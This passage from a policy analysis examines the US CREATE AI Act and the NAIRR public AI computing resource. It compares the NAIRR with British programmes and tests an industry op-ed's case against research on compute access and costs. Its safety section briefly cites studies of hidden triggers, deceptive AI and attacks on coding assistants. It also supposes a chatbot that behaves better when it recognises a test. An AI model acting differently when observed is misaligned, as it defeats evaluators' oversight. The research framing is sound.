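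A machine that a programme owns also falls behind newer ones. In a year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A programme that rents can switch to newer chips when its contract ends, and can rent extra computing time before a deadline without paying for idle machines afterwards. Donated computing costs the taxpayer least, but three of the NAIRR pilot's cloud donors had paused by September 2025, and no agency can plan a five-year project around donations that may pause.

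Multi-year money is less secure than it looks in the table. The roadmap promises to end the "cliff-edges" at which British machines reach the end of their lives with no replacement ready. Yet Salmon notes that the present British government and its predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had ever set aside money for the Edinburgh supercomputer. A published plan still helps because a university can use it to hire engineers and prepare a building, which is hard to do when a programme's budget might be zero next year.

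### What the US bill leaves undecided

Neither version of the CREATE AI Act specifies how much of the NAIRR's computing NSF should own, rent or accept as gifts. A lack of money may limit NSF's choice. A large machine requires a large upfront payment, as Britain and New York both found, and NSF could not count on receiving one because the act specifies no amount. NSF would probably keep sharing machines it had bought for other purposes and asking companies for computing credits.

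The bill also leaves NSF to decide how large awards should be, without guidance from Congress. With 10 million GPU-hours a year, NSF could support 1,000 projects of 10,000 hours or ten of a million. Small awards would spread computing across the country, as the pilot has done, while large ones would let a few teams train sizeable models, as the British safety experiments required on a smaller scale. NSF could divide the hours between the two, but it could still leave a gap in award sizes like the one in Britain between 10,000 and 50,000 hours.

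Both texts let NSF charge fees, but unlike the British rules, neither requires a company to cover a minimum share of its project's costs. Neither text guarantees any agency computing time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, could use the NAIRR because it belongs to an eligible federal agency. But if it needed a million GPU-hours to study a newly discovered danger, it would have to apply like everyone else, and the bill would not entitle it to priority.

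## The Fortune article and the case for passing the bill, tested

Foreign spending is only one part of the case that Björkman and Brewer made for the CREATE AI Act in July 2026. Neil Björkman heads US government affairs at Cognizant, where Betsy Brewer is a senior manager of government affairs. They acknowledge that the company has an interest in the bill, because it builds AI platforms, agents and models for businesses, and public research could make customers more willing to trust AI in hospitals, fraud detection, supply chains and old government systems. They do not mention that Cognizant endorsed the Senate bill in April, when its chief executive supplied a statement for the sponsors' press release, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young.

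Their argument has six premises:

1. A handful of companies hold almost all the computing, curated data and evaluation tools that advanced AI research needs.
2. The pilot has proved that a shared public resource works.
3. The bill picks no winners and places no new burden on industry.
4. China, Britain and the European Union are investing heavily, so the United States must act to keep its lead.
5. Start-ups and other AI companies outside the largest few would gain the most.
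6. Researchers with no profit motive could test private companies' models and identify risks.

Björkman and Brewer conclude that Congress should pass the bill. But most of these premises, if true, are reasons to give researchers more public computing. The argument for the bill also has to show that it would provide more computing than NSF will provide anyway, which they take for granted. They also recommend the Senate bill and call the House bill its companion, although the House committee had adopted a much weaker text six days earlier.

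### Who has the computing

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academics what computing they could use for a single experiment. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions, mostly doctoral students, replied over three weeks in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, then NVIDIA's newest data-centre chips, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs. The sample is small, and recruiting by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups may have attracted people with complaints.

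*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found the same typical number. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. The researchers collected 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences had accepted between 2022 and 2024, and picked out 5,889 about foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. They used a language model to extract the hardware each paper reported. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs, so they also surveyed 229 first authors.

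Hao and colleagues' other results fit less well with the idea that companies have nearly everything. Academics led 4,851 of the papers they studied, and company researchers led 1,425. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, accepted papers used slightly more computing on average than rejected ones, but the two groups largely overlapped. Evidently people can do publishable research on four GPUs. But a study of papers leaves out experiments nobody attempted, and only 13 percent of these papers dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

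Computing is also unequally distributed among researchers. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of natural language processing researchers in universities and companies, 15 of the 229 respondents had access to 86 percent of the GPUs reported.

#### Cheaper training and open weights

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how far a small laboratory could get by using its chips well. They timed a few steps of training under different combinations of efficiency techniques and extrapolated to the full run. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. With the best settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Their estimates for four sizes of Pythia, in days, show where a laboratory reaches its limits:

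| Parameters | Four RTX 3090s (desktop chips) | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

A patient team could train the two smaller models on equipment that many universities have. The largest would occupy four A100s for almost six months, and it is still small by companies' standards, which are rising quickly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models has doubled about every five months. At that rate, the saving on Pythia-1B would offset about seven months of growth.

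Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have done more to narrow the gap, because researchers don't have to pay to train them. Hao and colleagues found Meta's open-weight Llama models most often in the papers they studied. Researchers still need enough memory to load the model. Four A100s of the larger type hold 320 gigabytes together. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes and fits easily. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, so a team would need at least 13 of these chips just to load it.

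AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that cheap models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have not removed the large companies' advantage either. Improving on the best models still takes a lot of computing, and cloud companies earn money each time someone uses a model. The institute also notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek trained its model on answers from OpenAI's o1, in which case the cheap model depended on an expensive one.

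Björkman and Brewer are therefore right about training large models, but they exaggerate in extending the claim to advanced AI research in general. They give no evidence about data. Companies own much of it, but in fields such as medicine the main difficulty may be that nobody can easily share it. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, describes sensitive datasets as very hard to share between institutions, a problem that more chips would not solve.

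### What the pilot has proved

Björkman and Brewer call the bill "proven in pilot form". The pilot has shown that NSF can review applications and distribute computing to hundreds of teams, but it has not yet shown that the computing reaches researchers outside the strongest universities. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources were at the most research-intensive universities, and they used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

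That period ended just before the pilot began, so the figures don't measure the pilot's results. But the pilot uses many of the same machines, and researchers still apply with a written proposal, which is easier for a professor with support staff than for one with a heavy teaching load. Neither version of the bill reserves computing time for smaller colleges. If NSF published the pilot's GPU-hours by type of institution, readers could check whether it had done better.

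The House substitute leaves NSF's director to decide whether the pilot succeeded, a question Björkman and Brewer consider settled. The pilot's success is also an awkward argument for a new law, because NSF is already making the NAIRR permanent without one and told FedScoop that its normal appropriations would cover the operations centre.

### Would the bill pick winners?

The bill names no company and imposes no rules on industry, but critics complain that public money could still end up with the largest cloud companies. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study technology's effects on society, raised this concern with the task force that was designing the NAIRR. They argued that no institution truly separate from the big technology companies could build enough computing in the short or medium term. The government would therefore have to license it from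 those companies, they said, and would end up paying to extend the power that the programme was meant to reduce.

They expected the dependence to extend beyond chips, because cloud companies also supply the software researchers use, and so influence how they do research. They also thought the NAIRR would make the companies harder to regulate. They wanted the government to spend the money instead on scholarships for underrepresented students, social research on AI, and ways for people harmed by AI to influence its use.

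Google and IBM, which both sell cloud services, said the resource would use several providers and so would not give them a monopoly, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Big Tech Denies Cloud Monopoly Aspirations Amid Warnings by AI Research Groups*. FedScoop reported that Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, who sat on the task force, recommended a system like NSF's CloudBank, which lets researchers choose among cloud providers. Competition between providers would help stop any one company from overcharging, but the money would still go to a few very large companies.

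The pilot has so far proved the critics partly wrong. Universities and agencies own its regular machines, and companies have mostly donated computing rather than sold it. But those machines run largely on NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA and Microsoft account for most of the donations.

The current versions of the bill would let NSF avoid the problem or make it worse. The 2025 House bill required the NAIRR to include public cloud providers if Congress supplied the money. The House substitute and the Senate bill don't require this, so NSF could spend any new money entirely on publicly owned machines or entirely on cloud credits.

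#### Machines and credits

The choice between machines and credits may affect what scientists do with AI. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models. They used language models to classify whether each paper only mentioned a model, used it unchanged, or built on it, and to extract who supported the work. They compared papers from the same field and year, allowing for other funding and for authors from industry.

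Papers that acknowledged a company's cloud credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rely on an open-weight model, against a baseline of about 82 percent. They were no more likely than other papers to use or build on a model. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely both to rely on an open-weight model and to build on one.

One possible reason is that a researcher can run any downloadable model on a supercomputer but can spend a credit only on one company's platform. But people who already want a closed model may also be more likely to apply for credits, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. About half the difference in open-weight use disappears after adjusting for model size, and the difference is no longer statistically significant among papers whose authors' countries are known. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits.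 The findings give NSF a modest reason to prefer machines where the costs are similar, but they are weak evidence that credits let companies steer science.

### Keeping up with other countries

The foreign spending figures that Björkman and Brewer cite mix research computing with private investment and ordinary data centres. Even accurate figures would show only that other governments think public computing is worth buying, and they might be wrong.

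AI Now Institute and Data & Society also object to presenting the NAIRR as a way to beat China. They argue that talk of a "tech cold war" serves technology and defence companies, because it makes any regulation of American firms look like a national loss. Their objection is a good reason to be careful when companies cite competition with China, but it does not show that the competition is imaginary.

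Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data suggest that Chinese scientists may depend less on a national computing system than Björkman and Brewer's account implies. In 2023 to 2025, about 64 percent of the Chinese papers in their sample had public funding, more than in any other group. Yet only about 3 percent acknowledged help with AI infrastructure, compared with about 12 percent in the European Union. Chinese researchers were also the least likely to work with models available only through a company's online interface. Researchers in different countries have different habits of acknowledging help, so the figures may understate how much computing the Chinese state provides. Still, they suggest that an important source of Chinese scientists' independence is downloadable models, which American researchers can already use without a new law.

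A better version of the argument is about people and ideas. Björkman and Brewer write that the most important technologies have come from the overlap between universities, government research and industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also traces the ideas behind generative AI to universities. If academics can no longer try out ambitious ideas, companies may eventually have fewer discoveries to build on and fewer trained people to hire. That would be a reason to pay for university computing even if no other country did. But the bill authorises no money, so passing it would not by itself bring American spending closer to Britain's.

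### Which companies would gain

Björkman and Brewer predict that start-ups will benefit but the biggest gains will go to "thousands of AI-focused companies" between the largest cloud firms and the next great start-up. Cognizant is arguably one of them. Few of these companies could use the NAIRR themselves, because both texts require small firms to have received federal money. Cognizant is far too large to qualify as a small firm.

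The wording narrows access further. Any federal agency employee whose work required the NAIRR could use it, but someone from a small firm would have to be a "researcher, educator, or student" under both the House Science Committee's substitute and the U.S. Senate bill. Neither defines "researcher". A firm's machine-learning scientist would surely qualify, but an engineer who maintains its product might not. Both texts also require any fee schedule NSF sets to ensure that the NAIRR's main purpose remains research.

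Most companies would therefore benefit indirectly, by hiring graduates who trained on the NAIRR or by using methods that academics published. Those benefits could be large. But the biggest companies can read the same papers and usually offer higher salaries, so there is little reason to expect mid-sized companies to gain the most.

Other supporters make a more careful case. NOTUS's *Unlike Giant Companies, Many Small Businesses Can’t Afford AI Infrastructure* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concedes that the bill is "no silver bullet" but calls it a welcome step towards a fairer and more transparent market. It points out that researchers, students and small businesses may now have to partner with a large company to do work that needs a lot of computing. Free GPU-hours would give a small firm with a federal research grant an alternative.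 But the 2025 House bill, which was the current text when the article appeared in January, already had the federal-money requirement, so the headline suggested help for more small businesses than the bill would cover.

MacKenzie, in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, gives the view of Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on emerging technology. Carson argues that giving students, researchers and entrepreneurs the tools for AI research would bring more people into the field, speed up innovation and give more Americans a say in how AI develops. His argument is more convincing for students than for entrepreneurs, because a student needs only a place at an American university to be eligible, and the pilot has already reached thousands of students.

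### Independent research on safety

Researchers have already used public computing to study dangers that companies' own products could have. The two British studies described earlier, on hidden triggers and on stories about deceptive AI, needed it to train models from scratch. The Louisiana team that studied attacks on coding assistants used the NAIRR pilot.

Independent training experiments can also correct companies' explanations of their own results. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching images with text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective, the rule by which it learned to pair the two. Controlled experiments two years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues think more laboratories would run such comparisons if they could afford the computing. Similar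 experiments could correct explanations of safety results, where a company may credit a training method for good behaviour that has another cause.

Access to computing helps much less with research on closed models, which include many of the most widely used ones. Outsiders' programs can send questions to these models through an application programming interface (API). The NSF workshop report notes that researchers cannot get the models themselves, which limits what they can study.

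For example, a team might suspect that a commercial chatbot behaves better when it recognises a test. The team could send it thousands of questions through an API, which would require API credits but hardly any chips of the team's own. To find out which part of the model recognised the test, the team would need the model's parameters or a view of its internal calculations. To find out which stage of training caused the behaviour, it would also need earlier versions of the model and probably some of the training data. Even a large grant of free GPU time would not give the team any of this access.

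The 2025 House bill went a little further towards solving this, because it required the NAIRR to offer an API with "structured access" to AI models if money was available, but it would not have forced any company to take part. The House substitute and the Senate bill list models among the NAIRR's resources but do not require an API. Neither gives researchers a right to examine a company's model or stops a company from cutting off a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result.

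Supporters have long expected the NAIRR to help with safety. Stanford HAI (2022) backed the task force's proposal to set aside resources for research on trustworthy AI. In 2024 the coalition letter that SIIA signed said the bill would give researchers the computing they needed to analyse models and assess their risks. That was true then because the bill reserved a share of computing for safety and related subjects. Under the current texts, safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else for it.

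They might still do well, and there is a good reason to want them to. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports evidence that the private sector's dominance has already affected what safety researchers investigate. A NAIRR with its own machines would let them pursue questions that companies neglect. If it relied on donated credits and model access, donors could again influence which questions researchers study.

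### Money and scale

Björkman and Brewer write that the bill would "permanently remove" the shortage of computing, but they do not mention that the bill authorises no money. The operations centre's $35 million cannot make up for this, because NSF's terms exclude direct research and the purchase of infrastructure.

Computing time is also only part of what a project costs. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but the agency made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. A professor who wins 50,000 GPU-hours but loses her grant may have nobody to run the experiments. If NSF paid for a bigger NAIRR out of its existing budget, more researchers could get computing time, but fewer could have the money to hire a student.

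Supporters can reply that a law would make it easier to ask Congress for new money, and that free computing makes each grant go further. A team that doesn't need $46,000 for chips, as in the hospital study described earlier, can spend that money on people. This helps only if budget-writers respond to the law or if NSF's existing machines have unused time.

The objection that the NAIRR is too small is easier to answer. It is tiny beside a leading company's computing, but a typical laboratory has only four GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that eight H100s could train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model in 32 days. Four A100s would take almost six months. The 32-day run would use 6,144 GPU-hours, which would cost about $18,000 at $3 an hour, and the pilot has made larger awards than that. A small NAIRR can therefore make a large difference to one team, but not to every team at once,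 because the pilot's total of about 3,500 GPUs would provide only about 440 groups of eight.

### Private data and dangerous research

A shared resource would be more useful if it included government data, such as health records, but that would also expose the people whose records researchers used. AI Now Institute and Data & Society wanted the government to pause the NAIRR until it had solved this privacy problem. They warned that removing names is often not enough, and that more advanced mathematical methods of protecting privacy worked better in theory than in practice. They also pointed out that rules on using the NAIRR would do little once a model had left it, since a company could take an academic model trained on public data and sell it for another purpose.

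Stanford HAI supported a tiered system, in which researchers would get easy access to harmless data and face stricter conditions for sensitive records. The task force's secure zone followed the same principle. Refusing to share data can also do harm, because a hospital that cannot pool its records may never detect a rare complication. Tiered access is a good answer to the objection, but neither current text guarantees it. Neither text overrides existing privacy law, so agencies could go on refusing access.

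More computing could also help people who want to cause harm. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes that restrictions on computing can stop malicious people from building or modifying large models, and recommends a proper analysis of risks and benefits before anyone provides large amounts of computing. The NAIRR would be a poor choice for most such people, because applicants must give their names and institutions and describe their projects, while a cloud company will rent the same chips to almost anyone who pays. No one could use the pilot's machines to train a model that rivals the leading ones, either.

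Modifying an existing model takes far less computing. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70 to 80 percent of academics already used their few GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, training a finished model a little further. An ordinary award would therefore be enough to produce the kind of malicious-code model described earlier, so keeping awards small would not prevent it. A short safety review of the riskier proposals might prevent it, but neither text requires one.

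### The free-market case

No detailed free-market critique of the bill is known, perhaps because it authorises no spending. A critic would start by pointing out that companies already compete to rent out chips. A government programme has to guess which chips researchers will want in five years, and people who get computing free have little reason to use it sparingly. If Congress wants more AI research, it could give scientists larger grants and let them choose between chips, staff and data.

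John Etchemendy, one of the Stanford professors who first proposed a national research cloud, made part of this case. AI Now Institute and Data & Society quote him as telling the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years, while commercial providers invested heavily to keep their equipment up to date. He wanted the government to buy researchers' computing from companies instead.

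The usual reply is that markets underfund research because a company cannot charge everyone who benefits from a discovery. Russell Wald of Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that the bill would encourage work that is "not profit-motivated". Björkman and Brewer add that public researchers can work on longer timescales than companies that report earnings every quarter. These are good reasons for public funding, but they support larger grants as much as they support a shared resource.

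The case for sharing machines depends more on cost. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve the equivalent from Amazon for five years. If the machine ran constantly for those five years, each GPU-hour would cost 57 cents on the purchased machine and $1.86 on the rented one. The purchase price leaves out electricity, repairs and staff, which narrow the difference, and a small college might not have the staff. A national programme can spread those costs over thousands of users and keep the chips busy.

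Etchemendy's warning still applies to anything NSF buys, since an old machine is cheap only while researchers want to use it. But getting all its computing from cloud companies would increase the dependence that the AI Now Institute and Data & Society feared. NSF could own enough machines for steady demand and rent newer chips for projects that need them, but it would need a predictable budget to plan this.
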